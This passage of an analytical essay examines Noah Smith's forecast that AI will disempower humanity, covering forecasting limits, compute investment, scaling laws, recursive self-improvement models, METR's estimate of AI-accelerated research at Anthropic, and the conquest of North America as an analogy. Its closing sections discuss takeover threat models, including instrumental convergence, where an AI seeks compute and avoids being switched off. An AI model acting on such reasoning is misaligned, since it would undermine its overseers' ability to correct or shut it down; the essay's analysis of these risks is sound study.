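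Chollet had made a similar argument in a series of tweets that Smith quotes. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", he wrote. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, because the improvements eventually become too small to notice. This fits his 2019 definition of intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns information into skill, since no learner can get more out of information than it contains.

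How much a ceiling on intelligence matters depends on how close people already are to it. If a clever person learns 80% of what could be learned from the available evidence, the best possible mind is only 1.25 times as good, but if they learn 5%, it is 20 times as good. Chollet says that smart people aren't quite at the limit, but nobody has measured how far away they are, and in 2019 he saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was an upper bound.

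The world can also limit what intelligence can achieve. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If an error doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. One of Smith's readers mentioned a similar limit in computing. For some planning and scheduling problems, an enormous increase in compute lets a computer perfectly solve only slightly larger problems. Others replied that computers routinely solve very large problems of this type, since those that arise in practice are often easier than the worst case.

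The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in a passage Smith quotes, that there are few real tasks where human limitations are as severe as they are in chess. In other tasks, they say, much of the error is irreducible because events are partly random, and people already perform close to the best possible level. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

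### What a perfect forecaster would score

Forecasting is a good test of this idea because irreducible error can be calculated. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a candidate has a true chance of 0.7 of winning an election. A forecaster who says 0.7 will score 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if not, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. No other forecast does better on average. Someone who says 0.6 can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36, or 0.22. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q,

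expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. Someone who guesses 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, which is only 0.04 more than that of someone who knows the odds perfectly. A superintelligence could improve on the person who said 0.6 by only 0.01.

An advantage that small is also hard to detect. If the favorite had a true 0.7 chance of winning each of 100 independent elections, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that a perfect forecaster would score worse than someone who always said 0.6.

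But how much error is "irreducible" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a private poll will show that the candidate's chance of winning is either 0.9 or 0.3, with 0.9 twice as likely. Before reading it, a forecaster can do no better than to say 0.7 and expect a score of 0.21. After reading it, the forecaster can expect to score 0.09 two thirds of the time and 0.21 one third of the time, an average of 0.13. Better reasoning without the poll could not have achieved this improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore depends on AI not being much better than trained people at finding relevant information or at thinking about it.

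### Forecasting contests in 2026

Two 2026 contests on the forecasting website Metaculus bear on the prediction. Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won the cup before.

The other contest is a closer match because it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

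Neither contest quite tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The Cup doesn't require its human entrants to be trained or work in teams, and luck partly determines who wins a contest with many entrants. The second contest has the right kind of people, but Metaculus asks about many sorts of current events, so an overall score might not show whether humans or AIs lead on elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor also attach no number to "meaningfully", and even a perfect forecaster's advantage may be small.

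Taken literally, the prediction has not failed so far, because a tie isn't a win for AI. Two near-ties in a row after such a rapid rise fit equally well with AI having caught up with people just below a common ceiling and with AI passing people on the way up. The results will distinguish between these explanations only if one team starts to pull ahead, and it may take hundreds of questions to establish a difference of a few points.

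### Copies, speed and data

In reply to the ceiling argument, Smith says AI could transform the economy even if it never reasons much better than a person. The simplest of his three reasons is that AIs can be copied. The number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, but anyone with a data centre can run another copy of an AI. A limit on how intelligent each AI can be wouldn't limit how many can run.

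Copies of an AI help most when they can try different things and someone can recognise success. If each attempt at a problem had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly solve it. But copies with the same blind spot would all miss the same answer, and METR's tests suggest this is a real concern, since an AI's repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way. Copies would not improve the election forecast if they only repeated the reasoning, but they could help by each reading a different local newspaper.

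A reader objected on Noahpinion that companies don't endlessly build more of any other kind of machine, because each additional one brings in less than the last. Smith agreed, and expected the number of machines backing each person to keep growing, as it has since the industrial revolution, without output exploding to infinity.

His second reason is that AI can handle details nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks known to different employees. AI could study recordings and sensor data from a factory, suggest small changes, and test them much faster than people can. The same reader hoped AI could help but called the idea speculative, pointing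 out that a recording captures what workers do but not why. Smith agreed that the whole essay was speculative, but replied that AI can take in vast amounts of information and notice details that people easily miss.

The third reason directly challenges the ceiling. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Language models then learned to write fluently without anyone finding the rules. Smith suspects that other systems, perhaps economies or turbulent air, also follow patterns too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. He calls these patterns "cloud laws". If he is right, some of what looks like chance to a human forecaster isn't chance, and the irreducible error is lower for AI than for people.

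The reader replied that engineers already control many machines without a full theory of their behavior, using simple rules that correct each deviation as it appears. Smith asked why no such rule had ever produced natural language. His question is a good one, but the success of language models is weak evidence on its own that economies have hidden patterns too. Those models also had billions of pages of text to learn from, and there have been far fewer recessions to study.

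Copying is the safest of the three reasons because it needs no such discovery. It also changes Smith's argument. In February he said that humans were losing their place as the smartest type of thing on Earth. By July he was writing that the gain from copies has "very little to do with whether artificial intelligence is smarter than human intelligence". The gain depends on the number of copies, and so on how many chips and power stations people are willing to pay for.

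## Spending on compute, and AI that improves AI

By mid-February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced plans to invest about $650 billion that year, most of it in data centres. Smith included a chart of this spending in his essay. He used it to argue that AI's lack of long-term memory and its inability to learn on the fly would not last, because companies were adding compute very quickly and AI was starting to help write its successors.

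### Paying for the chips

In early 2026 a gigawatt of data centre cost very roughly $30–50 billion. If all of the $650 billion had gone into AI, it would have bought 13 to 22 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Sales were far smaller than this spending. OpenAI took in about $20 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year.

The investors were betting that customers would come later, and many did. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* tracks the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. This revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate during 2026. It helps pay for the next round of chips.

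The four companies haven't reported their last quarter, so the final total for 2026 isn't known yet, but construction clearly went ahead. An Axios article, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), attributed part of an upward revision in American growth to business investment in AI. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds over the year. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's own chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

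Investors became nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A fall in share prices makes it harder for companies to finance the new data centres that Smith's forecast depends on, though it doesn't shut down existing ones.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects total investment in AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. To reach that total alone, the four companies would have to raise their spending by nearly 60% a year, from $650 billion in 2026 to about $4 trillion in 2030. Patel and his guest, the chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel, discussed whether borrowing on this scale could push up interest rates and bankrupt countries that gain little from AI. Compute may well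 keep growing quickly, but that growth isn't automatic.

### What more compute buys

Companies keep buying compute largely because of scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how much better a model will guess the next word if it trains with more compute. Researchers call the size of its errors the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found a relationship close to this one:

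loss = k × C^(−0.05)

C is the amount of compute and k is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

This poor-looking bargain is attractive because the curve stayed smooth over an enormous range, so a company could estimate the loss it would get before paying for a training run. But each further 11% cut in loss still takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and the model and its training text have to grow too.

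The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. A small drop in loss may come with a useful new skill or with nothing a user would notice. The formula also describes only one way of building a model. If a model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so will those of a larger version trained the same way, so more compute alone doesn't produce a model that learns on the job.

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, the training on checkable problems that made the new coding tools possible. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a sizable share of all compute. If total compute triples every year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over two years, the compute for it grows 450-fold. After that the share can at most double, so growth soon falls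 back to threefold a year. The argument is sound, but the slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

### Memory and learning on the job

By late 2026, AI agents had a partial substitute for long-term memory. An agent can write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session, so it can remember that a client hates pie charts, though the underlying model doesn't change. Notes are less useful for skills that nobody can put into words, and as they pile up, the agent has more to read and is more likely to miss the relevant line.

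Learning on the job is worth a lot to an employer. An agent that can't retain what it learns starts every job in roughly the position of METR's contractors, who took many times as long as the regular staff to repair software they had never seen.

Patel is very optimistic about AI's pace, but on 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that missing learning abilities still limit models' productivity. He called it "totally wrong" to conclude from GPT-6 that it could do all office work. Nine months after Smith's essay, companies had found workarounds but had not solved the underlying problem.

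More compute may not be enough to make AI good at most work. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that a system can't get good at something without practice, and that for most work the material for practice doesn't exist. The internet is full of finished computer programs, but for negotiating a contract or running a campaign it has mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. AI systems doing research while confined to a data centre would have the same trouble inventing a better way to learn on the job, because they would need a wide range of real jobs to test it on.

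Reed admits that part of this is a guess, and simulations may turn out to be better practice than he expects. But AI has improved fastest where practice is easy to get, which fits his argument. If he is right, AI will gain the missing abilities as companies put it to work in one field after another, which is slower than adding chips.

### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Smith's other reason for confidence was that AI would help improve AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still. Such a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability is called an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve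 itself.

Economists have an equation for research that puts this into numbers:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI ability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort, and δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is usually between 0 and 1, because twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if they make later ones harder by using up the easy ideas.

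As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does it, R might rise in step with A. Replacing R with A gives

dA/dt = δ × A^(λ+φ)

Take λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.7, which add up to 1.5. Let A start at 1 and let δ be 0.5, with time t in years. The solution is

A = 1 / (1 − t/4)²

Ability is 4 after two years, 16 after three, and 64 after three and a half. Each doubling takes about 30% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at four years. Ability can't actually become infinite, so a shortage of chips or electricity, or a limit on intelligence, would have to stop the growth before then.

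Now make φ −0.3, so that the exponents add up to 0.5, and leave everything else alone. The solution becomes

A = (1 + t/4)²

Ability reaches 2.25 after two years, 4 after four, and 16 after 12. Each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last. AI does all the research in this example too, but its percentage growth still slows. The dividing line is a sum of exactly 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

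In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask whether the conditions for infinite growth in finite time are plausible. In this simple version, the condition is that λ and φ add up to more than 1.

A loop can also speed up progress without running away. Suppose every 1% of progress helps researchers make another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so AI doubles the pace of progress, and the pace then holds steady. (This corresponds to λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, with AI multiplying the work of a stock of chips that grows at a steady rate.) The loop runs away only if every 1% leads to at least another 1%.

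Intel provides an older example of such a loop. Its engineers use computers to design chips, which make the next computers more powerful. *When Machines Improve Machines* takes this example from Naam and points out that such loops have led to continued growth but hardly to an abrupt explosion.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop is already working comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test results, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

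On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied on scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

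METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without that help. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. METR adds that even the people who saw the hidden evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear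 only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of that too.

There are still good reasons to take the estimate seriously. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's own figures were also close to the estimate. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Anthropic may have had a reason to prefer the lower description, because METR found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from July had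 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

If METR's estimate is right, AI is already speeding up its own development a lot. But a feedback loop in which every 1% of progress led to only another 0.5% would also produce a doubling, so the estimate doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel thinks the loop will soon get much stronger. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but as of 13 November he expected it by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explains that he changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. Models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 were solving famous problems three years later, because companies could check the answers and give the models thousands of rounds of practice.

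AI research can be checked in a similar way, since a company can train a model with a new method and see whether it scores better. Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, while an AI company mostly wants a method that works, even without a theory of why. He adds that progress in AI comes largely from persistence and from combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because one of its main ingredients was already known.

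Patel also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show that AI became part of the work very quickly, but they don't measure how good the resulting research was.

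The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check most proofs with little computation, but testing a training method means training a model, and a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. A million automated researchers would have to share the available chips. They could choose their experiments more carefully than people do, which would help, but they would still need to run experiments.

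METR's estimate also doesn't show that AI is close to matching the best human researchers, which Patel expects to happen soon. AI can make a research team much faster by writing code and running experiments, even if people still have most of the best ideas.

### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better?

Smith had already published the opposing case, Naam's (2026) *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. By that estimate, every 1% of progress leads to only another 0.1–0.2%, and AI's help raises the pace of progress by 11–25% in total.

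METR's doubling suggests a stronger loop than that, about 0.5% for every 1%, but still well below the level at which it would run away. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because AI took over a rapidly growing share of the research during 2026, and a shift like that can raise the pace for a while without permanently strengthening the loop.

Naam argues that each step forward takes exponentially more compute and money, so better AI may be necessary just to maintain the current pace. He also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research. His statement that there was no sign of acceleration is now less convincing, because he published it in September, before METR's November report. Naam points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and writes that he "could well be next".

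The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view in November using their own estimates. According to Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they found that progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

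An explosion is less likely if ideas get harder to find, but it is still possible. If λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, a fixed team of researchers would take longer to achieve each percentage gain than the last. But the exponents add up to 1.3, so growth still explodes if AI does the research and its effort rises in step with its ability. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the effort that better AI can supply. Past data provide little evidence about this, since people supplied nearly all of the effort until very recently.

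Experts still disagree on the subject. In September, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Two months later, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference, since even a 20% chance would call for a plan.

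### Does Smith's conclusion need an explosion?

Nearly every discussion of AI safety Smith came across was about whether self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. By 20 November he had grown "increasingly skeptical" that this was the right debate to have, and the subtitle of his essay suggests it may be the wrong way to think about safety. He had hinted at the reason in September, when he introduced Naam's article. He called himself agnostic about the explosion and wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike "whether or not it explodes into an actual god in 2027."

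His February conclusion doesn't depend on explosive growth either. In the two worked examples, ability reaches 16 times its starting level after three years if growth explodes, and after 12 years if it slows. If people lost control at that level, they would lose it in both cases. Smith seems to have allowed for this from the beginning, since in the Chinese retelling of his essay, bottlenecks only delay disempowerment.

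Smith's forecast requires AI to keep improving until it is ahead of humans in the abilities that give control. That could be delayed for a long time if learning on the job turns out to require decades of real-world practice, or if investors stop paying for compute too soon. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would make both obstacles less important, because AI might solve the learning problem itself and get ahead before the money ran out. Without one, the forecast depends on companies continuing to build more data centres every year.

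The slower path also gives people more time to respond. Even very capable AI may take a while to change the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10–15 years and think 4–5% more reasonable. At 4.5%, an economy doubles in about 16 years. But growth figures measure how much an economy produces, and companies could hand a large share of their decisions to AI during those 16 years without producing much more.

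## The European conquest of North America as a model

Smith supports his second claim, that humanity's destiny is mostly outside its control, mainly with historical evidence. According to Huxiu's retelling of the paywalled half of the essay, he considers the arrival of European settlers in North America the best precedent for humanity's position relative to AI. Unlike the tiger, which is only an image, the conquest is a real event, so readers can check whether it happened the way he describes.

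### The buffalo question

When people ask whether AI will take their jobs, Smith thinks of a Sioux in 1840 asking whether white settlers will take his buffalo. They will, but that is the wrong question. The Europeans who conquered the Great Plains were there mainly to build a new civilisation and economy on the land where the buffalo lived, not for the buffalo themselves.

The history of the Crow, a neighbouring people, supports him here. The Point's *On Preservation* discusses *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book about the Crow chief Plenty Coups. The Crow could imagine defeat by the Sioux and had ideas about how to respond to it, but those ideas didn't help them understand what happened once the whites came. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups", for example by striking an enemy fighter with a stick or stealing a horse tied up in the enemy's camp. On the reservation,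 such acts lost their meaning. A programmer today can imagine losing her job to a machine, much as the Crow could imagine losing a war. If Smith is right, she has no good way to picture the larger change. The Crow's experience is a reason to be humble about the future, but it isn't evidence that the future Smith describes is coming.

In Huxiu's account, Smith describes the gap between Europeans and Native Americans as one between whole systems. He doesn't argue that Europeans were individually cleverer. Europeans had writing, companies, shipbuilding, advanced metallurgy and tightly run bureaucracies. Native Americans quickly learned to use guns and horses, but this didn't let them match the rest of the European system. Their numbers fell steeply, though millions live in North America today. As a group, however, they lost the power to decide their own future, and Smith thinks the same will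 very probably happen to humanity.

### Charlo's speech

The essay's epigraph, which Smith credits to Charlo, ends with the words "night enters our future with him". Charlo was head chief of the Bitterroot Salish, who lived in a valley in what is now western Montana. In 1872 the government sent James Garfield, a future president, to persuade them to move to a reservation further north. The published agreement showed Charlo's mark, but the original document didn't, and he always denied having signed. He stayed in the valley until 1891, when poverty drove him and his remaining followers north.

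Charlo gave the speech in 1876, after county officials tried to tax the Salish who had refused to leave. In it, he protests that the white man wants payment for things he never owned and never gave. A Missoula newspaper printed the speech in English that April. Charlo spoke Salish, so the words are at best a translator's, and editors of the time often polished such speeches to match how white readers thought a chief should sound. The image of day and night may therefore be partly someone else's work. The grievance is more likely to be Charlo's own, because it fits what he did over the next 15 years.

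The line reached a wider audience through the 1992 film *The Last of the Mohicans*, in which a Huron elder says a version of it. Huxiu says that Smith had this scene in mind. But the film is set in 1757, when Native nations still held most of the continent. Charlo expressed his despair more than a century later, in a valley full of settlers. Smith's account of the conquest has a similar problem with dates.

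### When did Native Americans lose control?

In Huxiu's version, Smith says that Native Americans permanently lost control of their destiny on the day Europeans first set foot on the coast. By contrast, the Oxford historian Pekka Hämäläinen estimates in *Indigenous Continent* (2022) that about 400 years passed after Columbus before any colonial power subjugated "a critical mass" of the Native people of North America.

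For much of that time, Europeans claimed the interior but controlled little of it. In about 1776, the Lakota (the western Sioux) seized the Black Hills of present-day South Dakota and began to build a large land empire. Spain and France claimed the same hills, and the United States later bought France's claim, but no Europeans lived there. Lakotas nearly killed Lewis and Clark when they came to explore the purchase. Further south, the Comanches traded plundered horses and captives for guns, and came to control more territory than all the Europeans north of the Rio Grande.

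Hämäläinen also explains why some societies fell much sooner. The Aztec and Inca empires had rulers the Spanish could capture or defeat and tribute networks they could then take over. The peoples further north had no such centre, so colonisers had to take the land piece by piece. He counts the Maya among the easy conquests, but his explanation works better if they are treated as an exception, because they lived in many separate states and Spain didn't conquer the last of them until 1697. The lesson for the present, if there is one, is worrying, because modern countries run on central banks, payment systems and government databases, and whoever controls those doesn't have to subdue people one by one.

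Other historians think Hämäläinen goes too far. Nick Estes, a Lakota scholar, called his earlier book on the Lakota "post-modern cultural relativism at its worst". Jameson Sweet, a Lakota and Dakota historian, rejects the idea of a Lakota empire and sees a desperate people trying to survive. Harper's accuses Hämäläinen of a double standard for admiring the Iroquois's diplomacy when they trade with their rivals but seeing weakness when the French do the same. He applies the word "weakness" to settlers 20 times and to Native groups once.

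The same review argues that he confuses holding land with holding power. The Comanches numbered perhaps 20,000 at their height, fewer than the population of Troy, a canal port in New York. The Lakota and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in 1876 but had no chance of taking Chicago. After Black Hawk, a Sauk leader, lost his 1832 war against the United States, his captors took him east. He said he'd had no idea that white people had "such large villages, and so many people".

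Smith's date is therefore wrong if "control" means the ability to make decisions and enforce them, because Native nations did that across most of the continent for centuries. He might instead mean that the outcome was already settled, but that is much harder to establish. Thomas Jefferson believed that a "law of nature" doomed Native peoples, which was a convenient belief for those taking their land. Hämäläinen replies that "nothing in America was preordained". That was probably no longer true by the 1840s, since Smith's worried Sioux lived near the height of his nation's power and it didn't save them. In 1620 much was still undecided. If AI follows the same pattern, people will still hold most of the power for a while and their choices will matter, but nobody will be sure when that period ends.

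### Settlers, disease and allies

Differences in population explain much of the outcome. In the mid-eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin noticed that the number of British colonists was doubling every 25 years. In 1800, according to Harper's, citizens of the United States and the people they enslaved outnumbered Native people by 9 to 1. A century later the ratio was 320 to 1, about 36 times as high. Doubling every 25 years multiplies a population by 16 in a century, so the settlers' growth accounts for most of the change. The remaining factor of about 2.2 came from the decline of the Native population.

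The Cherokee are a good test of whether systems or numbers mattered more. By 1828 they had their own script, a written constitution and a newspaper, so they had adopted a good deal of what Smith lists. In 1832 they won a Supreme Court case about their land, but the United States still expelled most of them within seven years. Their better system did not make up for being so heavily outnumbered by people who wanted their land.

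This part of the comparison supports Smith's argument, because companies can copy AIs far faster than colonists could raise children. If the number of AI agents per person doubled every year, it would go from 9 to 320 in a little over five years. But each settler family wanted a farm, and farms took land that other people lived on. A million more copies of a customer-service program would not displace anyone in that way unless somebody gave them something to take over.

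Disease fits the comparison with AI less well. The Native population of what is now the contiguous United States fell from perhaps five million at contact to under 250,000 around 1900, though estimates of the population at contact vary widely. War, massacre and expulsion caused part of the decline, but epidemics often came first. When the Pilgrims met Squanto in 1621, diseases from European ships had already wiped out his community. AI has no equivalent effect just by being present, so the conquest is a less useful model for AI the more it depended on disease.

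Historians now attribute less of the conquest to disease than they once did. Many Native societies had time to recover and develop some resistance, and hunger and bad living conditions caused much of the later illness. Settlers died in epidemics too. During the American Revolution, smallpox killed far more Americans than the British did.

Smith's summary leaves out the Europeans' Native allies, who may be the part of the story most relevant to AI. When Hernán Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Native soldiers. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spanish at first, then correctly decided that these strangers could help them defeat the Aztecs. Spain rewarded them with their own council and relief from some taxes, but they became subjects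 of the Spanish king like everyone else, and epidemics killed most of them.

Native peoples further north also joined the newcomers against neighbours they feared, because the newcomers had useful weapons. In the 1630s, rivals of the Pequots joined the English in a war that destroyed the Pequot confederacy, and Crow scouts later guided the American army against the Lakota. Native Americans were not a single side at the time, so none of these allies was betraying one.

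A government that gives AI more freedom to get ahead of a rival is in a similar position. It doesn't have to want AI to rule anyone, and its decision may be sensible given what the rival is doing. This parallel supports Smith's conclusion better than the gap in metallurgy does.

### What tribal nations kept

Smith's "for ever" is too strong as well. When Harper's published its review, the federal government recognised 574 tribal nations, whose reservations covered an area the size of Idaho. Tribes have their own governments, courts and police, and can levy taxes. The number of people who identify as Native American has risen from about half a million in 1960 to ten million, though the recent growth comes mostly from more people claiming the identity.

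The tribes' sovereignty is subject to federal power, however. In 1831 the Supreme Court called tribes "domestic dependent nations", and Congress can limit or remove their powers. In 2020 the Court ruled that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation in Oklahoma still existed for the purposes of criminal law, more than a century after the state had begun to act as if it didn't. That was a major victory, but the Court ruled this way because Congress had never abolished the reservation, and Congress still has the power to abolish it.

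The nineteenth-century historian George Bancroft wrote that the Pequots had "disappeared from the family of man". Today they own Foxwoods, a large casino in Connecticut, and by 1998 many members were earning more than $250,000 a year from it. They depend on American law for the right to run it, and in that sense they are still disempowered despite their wealth. But tribal nations make real decisions and win some of their disputes, so loss of control comes in degrees. If humans kept as much self-government as the Muscogee have, their future would be very different from a pet rabbit's life.

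### How AI differs from the settlers

People build and train AI and own the chips and power stations it runs on, whereas no Native nation designed the English, chose what they would learn, or could stop food reaching them from across the Atlantic. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a parody that summarises a dispute between Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist. In its account, Pinker treats people's control over AI as a safeguard, and Alexander replies that people will hand that control over themselves.

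There is some historical support for that answer. The first English colonists would have starved without Native food, and their hosts could reasonably have thought that this dependence kept the colonists under control. It ended when the colonists could feed themselves. AI's dependence on people would end only when machines could make chips and run power stations without them, which was still a long way off in 2026. In the meantime, owners can lose some practical control over AI while keeping their legal rights. A company that runs its payroll, ordering and customer service on AI still has the right to switch it off, but may have nobody left who remembers how to do the work.

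Training gives a company less reliable control over its AI than ownership does. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described AI in September as grown more than designed, and wrote that the results of large-scale training surprise even the people who carry it out. So a company can influence what its AI is like, which no Native leader could do with the English, but it can't simply specify the result.

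AI consists of many competing systems, and colonial America was also divided among rivals. Spain, France, Britain and the Netherlands were often at war with one another, and the Iroquois and others skilfully traded with one power to put pressure on another. Their position became much worse after France gave up its mainland colonies in 1763, because Britain then had less reason to seek their friendship. Competition among AI companies might give people similar leverage, but they could also lose it if one company bought or outlasted the others. While the competition continues, it gives each company a reason to hurry.

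Unlike the European settlers, AI may have no aims of its own. Pinker has argued for years that people who fear AI are attributing human ambitions to it. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* includes his explanation that intelligence and the will to power occur together in humans because natural selection produced both, and that a machine could be intelligent without wanting power.

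He is right that neither implies the other. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate steps. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* accuse him of ignoring it. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess would both benefit from more compute, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off first. Such an AI would seek power without valuing it for its own sake. This applies best to a system that plans far ahead and puts one goal above everything else. An agent that fixes a bug and then stops would have little reason to seek power.

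Most settlers in North America wanted to grow wheat and had no wish to rule over Native Americans. Yet millions of people pursuing such ordinary aims, backed by land companies and an army, took the continent from its inhabitants. AI agents that only carry out their owners' ordinary commercial aims could similarly leave other people with less and less say.

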